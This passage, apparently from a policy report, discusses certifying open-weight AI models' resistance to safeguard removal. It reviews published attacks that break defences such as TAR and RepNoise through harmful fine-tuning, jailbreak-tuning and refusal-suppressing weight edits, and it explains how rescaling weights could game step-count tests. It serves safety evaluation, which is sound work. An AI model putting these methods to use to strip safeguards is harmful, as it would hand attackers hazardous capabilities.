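Even if the test is updated often, a developer that knows its six attacks can train its model to resist those six. Defences already last much longer in their inventors' tests than against outsiders, and a fixed public test would give every developer the same advantage. Legally requiring developers to pass the test could make the problem worse. Jefferson Public Radio describes guidelines for policymakers in which Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues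 concluded that organizations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

A laboratory could therefore split the test in two, running the listed attacks first and then using the rest of the budget for attacks it chooses itself, with training data the developer has not seen. A model would have to pass both parts.

The free part would make results less repeatable, since a skilled laboratory would break models that a mediocre one would pass. It would also weaken the promise of public criteria, because the developer could not know in advance exactly what its model would face. Without it, though, the test would include only known attacks and would mostly measure how well the developer had prepared for them. The loss of repeatability matters most when a model passes, because when a model fails, the retrained copy proves that the attack worked. The value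 of a pass would depend on how well the laboratory had done in proficiency tests.

### Finding enough experts

The standards committee, the laboratories and the accreditor all need people who understand fine-tuning attacks, and each person can fill only one of these roles at a time because the roles must be kept separate. For example, someone who works for a laboratory should not assess it for the accreditor. A modest scheme might need 35 specialists: 12 on the committee, four in each of five laboratories and three to advise the accreditor. The laboratories would also need biologists and hacking experts to judge the retrained models' answers.

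Nobody has counted how many people could fill these posts. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators, so there is interest, but not all of them specialise in tampering. The research community looks small. Stephen Casper, for example, is an author of TamperBench, the review of open problems in managing open-weight models, and the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. If he joined the committee, he could not reasonably run one of the laboratories too.

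Narrower accreditations would make the shortage easier to manage. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting AI auditors at several tiers, with endorsements for particular specialties. One laboratory could then qualify only for fine-tuning attacks and send the retrained models to another that employs biologists. The accreditor could borrow university researchers for a few days a year instead of hiring its own.

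A scheme could also start with two or three laboratories that issue test reports, and add certificates once proficiency tests had shown which laboratories were good enough. This would be realistic, but there would be little competition, and a developer in a dispute with one laboratory would have only one or two others to use.

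## Researchers test published safeguards by trying to break them

Many of the specialists an accredited scheme would need already attack safeguards in their research, without needing a contract or licence. A team that invents a defence usually publishes its code and a protected model, so other teams can try to break it. If capable people keep trying and failing, confidence in the defence grows. This works as an informal kind of certification.

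Cryptographers have worked this way for decades. In 1997 NIST invited anyone to propose a new encryption method, and fifteen designs entered the competition. Cryptographers attacked them in public, sometimes to knock out a rival's entry, and in 2000 NIST chose the design that became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES now protects much of the world's internet traffic. People trust it mainly because experts have known its every detail for more than 25 years and none has published a practical way to break it.

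Safeguards in open weights seem well suited to the same treatment. The inventor of a defence can't choose the attackers, limit their budget or stop them from publishing a bad result. Rival researchers have a reason to try hard, because breaking a well-known defence makes a good paper, and anyone who doubts their result can download the same files and repeat the attack. Like real attackers, these researchers can do anything with the weights, whereas a contracted evaluator may test only what its contract covers.

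### TAR and RepNoise

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first trains the model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. The developer then repeatedly simulates a short, 64-step fine-tuning attack and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less.

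The early version of the paper, from August 2024, claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard, TAR, even after thousands of steps. The team had tried up to 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% without TAR. With TAR it scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing, and an average of 31.3% after the attacks. Models with the other defences tested climbed back to between 57% and 60%. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%.

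RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and colleagues published the same year, trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into random noise. They reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

By December 2024 Qi and colleagues had retested both claims, using the models the inventors had released. In the original RepNoise test, the training examples always came in the same order. Qi's team shuffled them, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. In two of the three set-ups, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR's inventors had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi's team ran each of these attacks five times, the best run of each attack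 scored above 60%.

The inventors had not misreported anything, because their figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found. They had drawn a strong conclusion from too few runs. Their average also hid the attacks that worked. In a hypothetical example, 27 attacks leave a model at 25% and one restores it to 70%:

(27 × 25 + 70) / 28 ≈ 26.6

An average of 26.6% looks like guessing, even though one copy scores 70%. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that a common form of fine-tuning largely broke TAR but, as Qi and colleagues point out, didn't emphasise this in their claims. Twenty of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard were variations of one attack on the same data.

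Other small changes overturned the results. Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training program with a widely used one, and the attacks became more reliable. They didn't need to fine-tune an early TAR model. Its score rose from about 25% to more than 45% when they put the questions in its normal chat format and read its full answers. A revised model fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

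Their most damaging finding is that two defences, RepNoise and TAR, probably hid harmful knowledge rather than removing it. Fine-tuning a RepNoise-protected model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. A TAR-protected model's biology score largely recovered after training on material that TAR was designed to leave alone. In both cases the training was harmless, so it could hardly have restored knowledge that the defences had removed.

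Public criticism seems to have led Tamirisa and colleagues to scale back an exaggerated claim within months, with no regulator or fee involved. The version they published at a conference in 2025 claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps, and in a later text they thank five members of Qi's team for discussions.

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder, but they caution against relying on them too much in their current state. They recommend narrower claims, like those made for household safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover longer attacks or better tools.

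### Longer resistance from filtered data

The strongest claim so far comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtered training data by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). They searched the training documents for suspicious terms, such as the names of pathogens. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. A gentler version used a small AI classifier to check some of the flagged documents again. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

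The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The institute's claim of a more than tenfold advantage over defences added after training is based on this test. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison, explaining that it is expensive and delicate, and that two other teams had found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Informal certification works this way in practice. Specialists who read about the attacks stopped treating TAR as the benchmark for other defences, though nobody revoked its approval.

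*Deep Ignorance* also reports that another defence helped stop the filtered models from using hazardous documents in the prompt, but that no combination of defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology test, well below Llama-3-8B's 70.5%, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

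Filtering did not work for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one filter succeeds and another fails. It is unclear whether an independent team has seriously tried to break the *Deep Ignorance* models, although anyone can download them, along with an unfiltered model for comparison. The 10,000-step result has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

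### The attacks of May 2026

Researchers kept developing defences after TAR. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen, twelve of them published since 2025. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The rest let the model learn it but try to make that training ruin the model's other abilities. All fifteen are designed to stop a limited attacker, for example one who trains for only a few steps or changes the weights only slightly, but anyone who has the weights can keep training.

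Zloczower and colleagues tested this by building six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) into four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They attacked every combination at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, in 3,375 steps. The team scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and measured general ability during the runs.

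All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning, by 0.372 on average. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest intensity. After three passes through the data, the six protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one scored 0.528.

But "72 out of 72" makes the defences look worse than they were, because it counts any increase in harmfulness, and the smallest was 0.022. Harmfulness for Zephyr with VAA never rose above 0.069 at any intensity, though that model was weak to begin with, scoring 0.425 for general ability against 0.664 for unprotected Zephyr. On Qwen3 at the highest intensity, harmfulness with VAA peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. VAA partly worked in that case, because the attacker was left with a poor model.

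The inventors could raise other objections. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, although Qi and colleagues had shown how much results vary between runs. Zloczower and colleagues also built the protected models themselves, and a poor copy of a defence is easier to break than the original. They adapted SAM-unlearning, which its inventors had designed to remove biological knowledge, to a different task. These objections might explain why one defence or another failed, but they hardly explain why all six did so badly on Llama-3.1.

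Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested only two defences, TAR and the newer SEAM, which tries to make harmful training ruin the model. They used two well-known attacks that need little compute and no fine-tuning. One is the kind of edit used to make the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered before the attacks and after the most successful one.

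| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary refusal training | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR held up noticeably better, but how much better is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. For TAR on HarmBench, one table gives 33% for the weight edit alone and another gives 77% for what appears to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also count a request as answered if any of up to 96 altered copies of the model answers it, so a single copy would answer fewer requests.

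Neither defence was designed to resist such attacks, so these results don't contradict what the inventors claimed about fine-tuning. But they show a serious problem for a certifier, because a certificate could truthfully state that a model's refusals survive 5,000 steps of fine-tuning even though an attacker could remove them without training the model.

Kuo and colleagues propose an addition to the training that reduces the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%, and other researchers now need to try to break it.

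### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

Casper and colleagues describe a wide gap between the resistance that inventors claim for their defences and what outside tests confirm. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In the outside tests that Casper and colleagues know of, the most any defence has withstood is several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

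These numbers have different units. Each step uses one batch of examples, so

number of steps = number of examples shown / examples per batch

Going through 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps with eight examples per batch, but only about 156 with 64. An inventor who claims a defence survives 10,000 examples and an outsider who confirms it survives 300 steps may therefore not disagree. Comparing defences requires converting the numbers first, which isn't possible if a paper leaves out the batch size.

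For some defences, the gap between claimed and independently confirmed resistance is real. TAR's inventors claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 10,000 steps, far more than the several hundred that outsiders have confirmed for any defence. Five people worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review by Casper and colleagues, but they could not count their own test as outside confirmation. The review also makes its comparison in a passage about defences added after training.

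Outside researchers have refuted TAR's original claim, so nobody should certify a model based on it. The claim for filtered data is still unresolved, and a certifier could commission the attack that hasn't been tried.

### What silence means

Informal certification works well for a defence that many people want to break. Several teams have attacked TAR, partly because its claim was bold and its model was easy to download. Other defences get much less attention. Of the fifteen in the survey by Zloczower and colleagues, six appear in none of the attacks by the Zloczower, Kuo or Qi teams: T-Vaccine, Antibody, LoX, AntiDote, KT-IPA and MLAC. Some of these may be better than TAR, but a reader who finds no published attack on them can't tell whether they are strong or too little known for anyone to have tested them.

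Researchers make this worse by rarely publishing failed attacks. A student who spends two months trying and failing to break a defence has little to publish, but a certifier would want to know about the attempt. A public register could help. Attackers would enter the model, methods and budget before they start, and the result afterwards, whatever it was. If a defence had no entries, that would then mean nobody had tried to break it. Standard test suites such as *TamperBench* also make it less work to test defences that attract little interest.

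Even cryptographers can wrongly believe for years that a method is secure. SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, was based on a 2011 design and reached the fourth round of a NIST competition in July 2022. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. AES has been studied far more, and for far longer, than SIKE had been, and no defence for open-weight models has received anything close to the scrutiny SIKE did.

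Nobody is accountable for the verdict either. Qi and colleagues are responsible for their experiments, but they never agreed to tell the public which models are safe, and they have no duty to test the next version. If a defence survives three papers and then fails, a company that relied on it has nobody to complain to. Researchers also choose what they test, so a developer can't make anyone attack its model before release. Some researchers may also hesitate to attack a company's model without legal protection.

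For a finished model, open attack also comes too late, because outsiders get the weights only when everyone else does.

### Methods can be tested before large models use them

Supporters of open attack have a good answer to the problem of timing. Before publishing its large model, a developer can test a defence by applying it to a small, harmless model, publishing that and inviting attacks for a year. If the defence fails, the developer hasn't released anything dangerous. Researchers already work roughly this way. The protected models that Qi, Zloczower, Kuo and their teams attacked all had at most eight billion parameters.

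Tests on a small model are weak evidence that a safeguard will hold on a large one, because nobody has a rule for calculating how scale affects safeguards. Designers of encryption do have such rules for some changes of scale. For example, each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters, roughly 15 times as many as the largest protected model in these studies.

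There is little evidence on how model size affects safeguards, and it is not reassuring. Kuo and colleagues tested Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on the BeaverTails requests. With TAR, the most successful attack got answers to 16%, 22% and 28% of them, so the protection weakened with each increase in size. With SEAM, the figures were 61%, 80% and 73%, which shows no clear trend. Three sizes are too few to predict what would happen at 117 billion parameters.

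Differences other than size also matter. VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr but not on Llama-3.1, a model of similar size. If dangerous material was filtered out of the training data, a large model may also work out the missing facts from the harmless text that remains, or relearn them from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

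A defence's failure on small models is therefore more informative than its success. If several teams easily break it on every small model they try, a developer would need strong new evidence before relying on it in a large one. If it survives, the developer has good reason to use it but still doesn't know whether it works in the large model.

Cryptography has the same limit, and NIST deals with it by judging methods and products separately. People trust AES because it has withstood public attack, but encryption products for the US government still have to go through NIST's laboratory scheme, because a company may implement a sound method badly. A certifier of open-weight models could likewise accept only defences that outsiders had attacked in public for at least a year with stated budgets, and then have a laboratory attack the actual model file before release. Developers would have to disclose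 their defences early, and if few outsiders wanted to attack a defence, its developer might have to pay someone to do it.

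## What a passed test can show

Each of these candidates would certify a model on the same kind of evidence, namely failed attacks on its safeguards. Their supporters disagree first about how much a failed attack proves, and therefore about whether anyone can certify durability.

### The claim in exact form

A durability certificate that others could check would have to take this form:

for every attack in the set A that costs at most B: score after the attack ≤ T

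A is a stated set of attacks, B is the attack budget and T is the highest acceptable score on a named test of hazardous capability.

The certificate also has to specify whether B limits each run or the attacker's total across all runs. Someone who makes 200 runs of 1,000 steps stays within a limit of 1,000 steps per run but uses 200,000 steps in all.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a guaranteed minimum number of training steps before the model learns the harmful task to a given level. A certificate that covers one attack is "attack-relative", and a "robust" one has to hold for the fastest attack in a family. The definition averages over the random differences between runs of the same attack. A certifier should be stricter and require the minimum to hold in every run.

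A tester can try only some of the attacks in A, so

highest score the tester finds ≤ highest score that any attack in A can reach

A score above T therefore proves the claim false, but a score below T doesn't prove it true.

Even a failure needs checking if the score comes from a short exam. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has less than a 2% chance of getting 35 or more right. But if a tester makes 60 copies that all guess, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores that high is roughly 60%. The tester should retest the best copy on new questions before announcing that a safeguard has failed.

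### Sixty failed attacks

Failed attacks tell a tester more if they are a random sample. Suppose a family contains every combination of training data and settings for one kind of fine-tuning. The tester draws 60 combinations at random, and none of them pushes the score above T. If a share p of the family would succeed, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit for p:

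(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The tester can state with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the family succeeds. But the attacker needs only one success. If the true rate were 5%, someone who made 200 random runs would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95^200 ≈ 0.99996

More testing helps, but slowly. The last column of the table assumes that the true success rate equals the upper bound.

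| Failed runs in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 5% |

To show that the attacker's chance of success is at most 5%, the tester needs about 58 failed runs for every run the attacker can make. After 60 failed runs, the tester cannot show by counting that the true success rate is zero, though it may be.

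The calculation also assumes random sampling, whereas good testers use the results of early runs to choose later ones. This makes them more likely to break the model, but it also means the runs aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply. Attackers can search the same way, so 200 well-chosen runs are probably more dangerous than 200 random ones.

The bound applies only to the family of fine-tuning methods tested. Sixty failed attempts to remove the safeguards with one kind of fine-tuning put no upper limit on how often a different method would succeed.

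### What a guided search finds

*TamperBench* tested 21 models with nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, six fine-tune it on harmful examples presented in various ways, and one leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal representation of the prompt. For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a program tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, using the results so far to pick the next one. Searching for settings for the ninth attack would have taken too much computation, so *TamperBench* used settings from earlier research.

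The team scored harmfulness from 0 to 1. From each search, it kept the most harmful copy whose score on a general knowledge exam had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, one search produced a copy of Qwen3-8B whose exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

The most harmful copy of every model scored above 0.74. The most effective attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful training examples with wording that encourages the model to comply. It averaged 0.84, and the other attacks that trained on harmful examples averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. The attack on internal representations had comparatively little effect on models with seven or eight billion parameters. A laboratory that used only that attack might have passed models that any of the other attacks would have broken.

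*TamperBench* also shows how much the verdict depends on the attack budget. In a further experiment, the researchers tuned Booster, a defence that tries to limit how much one harmful training step can achieve, for Qwen3-8B. They then ran a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful training data. The protected model reached a harmfulness score of 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the unprotected one. At full strength, the same kind of attack brought every protected model in this experiment to at least 0.82. A certificate that the protected model resists fine-tuning would therefore have been true only for the smaller budget.

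The score also depends on the grader. *TamperBench* used two automatic graders, the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini and a small model trained for the task. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with the first and 0.62 with the second. If a standard required this average to stay below 0.70, Qwen3-4B would fail with the first grader and pass with the second, so the certificate should name the grader too.

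*TamperBench* is limited as evidence about certification because it measured whether models comply with harmful requests, not whether they have dangerous knowledge, and its main experiments included no models above eight billion parameters. Smaller searches on two larger models suggest that size doesn't protect refusals. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version. But missed attacks don't weaken the finding that all 21 models failed, because a better attacker could only have made the results worse.

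### Measuring during the attack

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, also measure it along the way. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and stop every 100 steps to ask it questions about hazardous biology and questions from three general tests. At each stop, t, they calculate a tamper resistance score:

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

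Safety is the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on the general tests. A model that loses either gets a low score. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the curve of these scores over the whole attack:

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt

The published values fit a scale on which the whole attack has length 1, so the TRI works like an average of the scores.

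Suppose two models both have a capability of 0.60 throughout, and their safety eventually falls from 0.75 to 0.30. Before-and-after tests give them identical results, with a final score of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. But the first model's safety collapses at step 50 and the second's at step 400:

first model: 0.60 × (0.75 × 50 + 0.30 × 450) / 500 ≈ 0.21

second model: 0.60 × (0.75 × 400 + 0.30 × 100) / 500 ≈ 0.40

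The TRI shows that the second model's safeguards withstood more fine-tuning steps. That would matter to a certifier, because an attacker limited to 300 steps would break only the first model's safeguards.

Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that some models partly recovered for a while during the attack instead of declining steadily. An attacker can keep the copy from the worst point, so a laboratory that tests only the final copy may miss the most dangerous one.

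The TRI would make a poor passing score, though, because it averages over the attack, and a certificate has to cover the attack's worst point. It also mixes resistance to tampering with general ability. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first of eleven models, with 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Llama 3 with TAR, a defence that outsiders had already broken, came last because it had lost most of its general ability. The paper gives the TRI for Llama 3 with TAR as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another.

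Small differences in the ranking mean little. When the researchers halved the number of examples per training step, the TRI of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.314 to 0.292. That drop is larger than the gap in the ranking between this undefended model (0.316) and the best of the three defended ones (0.321).

### Attacks outside the set

An attacker who runs a model on their own computer can attack it without changing its weights, by giving it malicious standing instructions, writing the first words of its answer, or suppressing the internal signals that lead it to refuse. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested such attacks on three models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its original training; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B meant to lose its abilities if someone trains it on harmful data. Safeguards meant to resist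 harmful fine-tuning remained brittle, and harmful answers increased substantially.

These attacks would fit within any realistic budget, but a certificate whose set A contains only fine-tuning would not cover them or the attacks by Kuo and colleagues. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

If one attack's success predicted the success of others, a laboratory could test a few attacks and draw conclusions about the rest. Che and colleagues looked for such a pattern. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B and saved the models at several stages. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They attacked each model with five methods that work through prompts and six that tamper with the model.

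The more successful of two harmful fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack unknown to the colleagues who had built the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. For these models, a fine-tuning test usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, including prompts the testers had never seen.

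Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of all eleven attacks, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses. But the harmful fine-tuning attacks differed from the others and from one another, so a laboratory could not safely infer the result of one from another. All the models came from Llama-3-8B. In a smaller experiment on refusals, with nine models, the researchers found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation.

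A defence built specifically against fine-tuning could make retraining harder but leave the model vulnerable to attack through prompts. A fine-tuning test would then no longer give a cautious estimate of how well the model resists other attacks. The ICML results suggest that this happens.

### Same answers, different resistance

Rosati and colleagues show that proving a model's dangerous knowledge is gone would not be enough to certify the model. If it were enough, certification would be easier because no one would need to attack the model. Their simplest example is a model with one adjustable number, a. Its input x is either 1 or −1, its output is a × x, and the right answer is x.

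The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 therefore changes a from 0 to 1, after which the model is right every time.

Real models are far more complicated, and removing knowledge from them may still slow an attack. But a certifier who measured only how much information was left could not guarantee that it would.

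The same researchers also found a problem with counting training steps. A model multiplies many pairs of internal numbers, and 12 × 2 gives the same result as 6 × 4. Rescaling such pairs produces a different file that, apart from rounding, gives the same answers as the original but may learn faster or slower. The researchers tried this on the *Deep Ignorance* models, whose filtered training data is credited with the longest claimed resistance to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered versions on a hazardous biology exam for 293 steps, three times each, and held back some questions to test what the models had learned.

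| Model | Final accuracy on the training questions | Final accuracy on the questions kept back | Median steps to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling erased the filtered model's advantage on the training questions. On the held-out questions, the filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though its scores varied by about five points between runs. The paper calls the filtered models' resistance an artifact of how their numbers were scaled. Three runs of 293 steps are weak evidence for that, since the original study reported resistance over 10,000 steps. The paper later limits its conclusion to these runs and this budget. Domenic Rosati also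 helped to invent RepNoise, a competing defence.

The unfiltered, slowed model should worry a certifier more. It had been trained on all the dangerous material, yet it took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model. A developer could use the same method to pass a test limited to 200 steps, and an attacker could undo it in one pass through the relevant weights, without any training. A certifier would miss this if its set of attacks didn't include rescaling before fine-tuning.

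### Refuse, or certify narrowly

People who accept all these results can still disagree about what to do. Those who consider certification premature can point out that a pass depends on the settings, the grader, the scaling of the weights and the skill of the tester, none of which is a property of the safeguard. They can also point out that durable safeguards seem to be rare.

If a laboratory can break 80% of breakable safeguards and certifies every model it fails to break, the share of its certificates that are deserved depends on how many of the models it tests are durable. If only two of 100 models are durable, it will miss about 20 of the 98 breakable ones and issue about 22 certificates, of which two (9%) are deserved. If 40 are durable, it will miss about 12 of the other 60 and issue about 52 certificates, of which 40 (77%) are deserved. For refusals, the published attacks suggest that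 the first case is closer to the truth.

Supporters of a narrow certificate can reply that the laboratory could have stated, without claiming that any of these models was durable, that 300 runs of eight listed attacks, each up to 1,000 steps, had not raised the score above 0.30 by 1 December 2026. That would be true of all 22 models in the first case, and useful, because a model that fails on the first low-effort attempt is worse than one that survives 300. The ratings for household safes that Qi and colleagues recommend as a model work this way. The date matters because new attacks make the result less informative over time.

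The narrow certificate is the better answer if readers take its conditions into account, but they may not. A company could leave out the conditions and advertise its model as "certified to survive fine-tuning", and most customers could not judge whether 1,000 fine-tuning steps is a lot. The certificate would also be a weak reason to publish a model with specialist knowledge of pathogens, since an attacker may have a larger budget than the one tested.

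Certifying harmlessness instead of durability has the same problem. A tester who fine-tunes a model to find out how dangerous it can become finds only a lower bound on that danger. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss, for instance, depends on the company's own attack having been strong enough.

### Evidence that would decide it

An experiment could settle part of the dispute. Three independent laboratories could each attack the same 20 model files with the same budget, test and threshold, without seeing one another's work. If they agreed on nearly every model, a pass would depend mostly on the model. If one laboratory kept breaking models that the others had passed, a pass would depend mostly on who did the testing, and certification would have to wait for better laboratories or stricter proficiency tests. As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have published such a comparison.

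Existing studies offer only a rough substitute, because they used different versions of a defence and different budgets. Several groups have tested Llama-3-8B with TAR. Che and colleagues raised its hazardous biology score no higher than 36% with fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps, while Qi and colleagues exceeded 60% with much longer attacks, so both results can be right. The groups agree much more closely on the damage to the model's general abilities. *TamperBench* measured a fall from about 45% to 18% on its knowledge exam. Che and colleagues also found severe losses, as did Dahlgren and Muhamed.

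The two frameworks nevertheless rate TAR differently. *TamperBench* found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, more than the other published defended models did, while *TamperTest* ranked it last. The results differ because *TamperTest* counts lost ability against a model's resistance, while *TamperBench* reports lost ability separately. Laboratories would have to settle such scoring choices before agreement or disagreement between their results could be informative.

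The three laboratories could also agree because they all used the same software and published attacks, and so missed the same weaknesses. To check for this, other researchers could return a year later and attack the models that had passed, with the same budget but using methods published since the original test. If the safeguards survived in nearly all of the models, that would be evidence that a pass predicts some resistance to attacks outside the original set, which repeating the original attacks cannot show. If most of them failed, readers would have learned little from even a carefully worded certificate about the attackers they would face.

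## Access, and independence from the developer

How much a passed test shows depends partly on the tester's resources, and before release only the developer can supply most of them. Even a tester with everything it needs may be reluctant to report a failure if the developer chose it and pays its fee.

### What a certifier needs

The certifier needs the final weights. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI used a near-final version, and such a test can't show whether the last changes weakened a safeguard. A certifier with the final file can also check on release day that the developer published that same file.

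Testers can use earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to measure how much a safeguard contributes. If a protected model becomes harmful after 400 steps of fine-tuning, and a checkpoint from before the developer added tamper resistance becomes harmful after 380, the safeguard added only 20 steps. A model trained on filtered data has no such checkpoint, because the developer filters the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* trained an unfiltered version for comparison, but few developers would pay to train a very large model twice.

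The certifier also needs a description of the safeguard and the data used to train it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can judge a developer's fix better if they know how it works and have the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after the fix. For example, a tester who knows which attacks the developer simulated in training can try different ones. A certifier has only weeks to work out how a safeguard functions, while attackers have years, so giving the certifier information that a real attacker wouldn't start with is less unfair to the developer than it may seem.

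Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning usually requires precisely configured code and carefully chosen settings, which can take weeks or months of testing to get right. Fine-tuning tools built for the model's architecture, the layout of its internal parts, save much of that time. Without them, a certifier might run a weak attack and mistake its failure for evidence of a strong safeguard. The certifier should still try other software, since Qi and colleagues found their attacks on TAR more reliable after they replaced the inventors' training program.

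Someone other than the developer should supply the hazardous test questions, because the developer could otherwise train the model to do badly on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They add that in fields such as biosecurity, the questions and answer keys may be too sensitive to publish.

Finally, the certifier needs enough time. If a test consists of 300 fine-tuning runs of 12 hours each and the laboratory can do ten at once, the runs alone take

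300 × 12 / 10 = 360 hours = 15 days

Setting up the attacks and having biologists check the answers would take longer. The 30 days that American companies can offer their government might be just enough, provided the developer doesn't change the weights during that time.

### Why prompts are not enough

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper because outside audits of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access. They object that a model has too many possible inputs for a tester to learn its general behavior from a finite number of prompts. They think a poor audit could be worse than none, because it can create unwarranted trust.

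"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" classifies fine-tuning as requiring more than the grey-box access that OpenAI wants to give assessors. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and tested the model, including code, training data and internal results.

In the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a commercial algorithm auditor who uses black-box methods disagrees with the paper and was "not very impressed" by it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit requires and values it because the results match how the system behaves in practice. That holds for software a company runs on its own servers, such as a program that sorts job applications. For open weights, though, testing with prompts alone shows how the model behaves only for users who leave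 it unmodified.

### A fine-tuning interface or a copy of the weights

A developer can let a certifier fine-tune the model through an interface, without handing over the weights. The developer's own software does the training, and the certifier doesn't need large computers.

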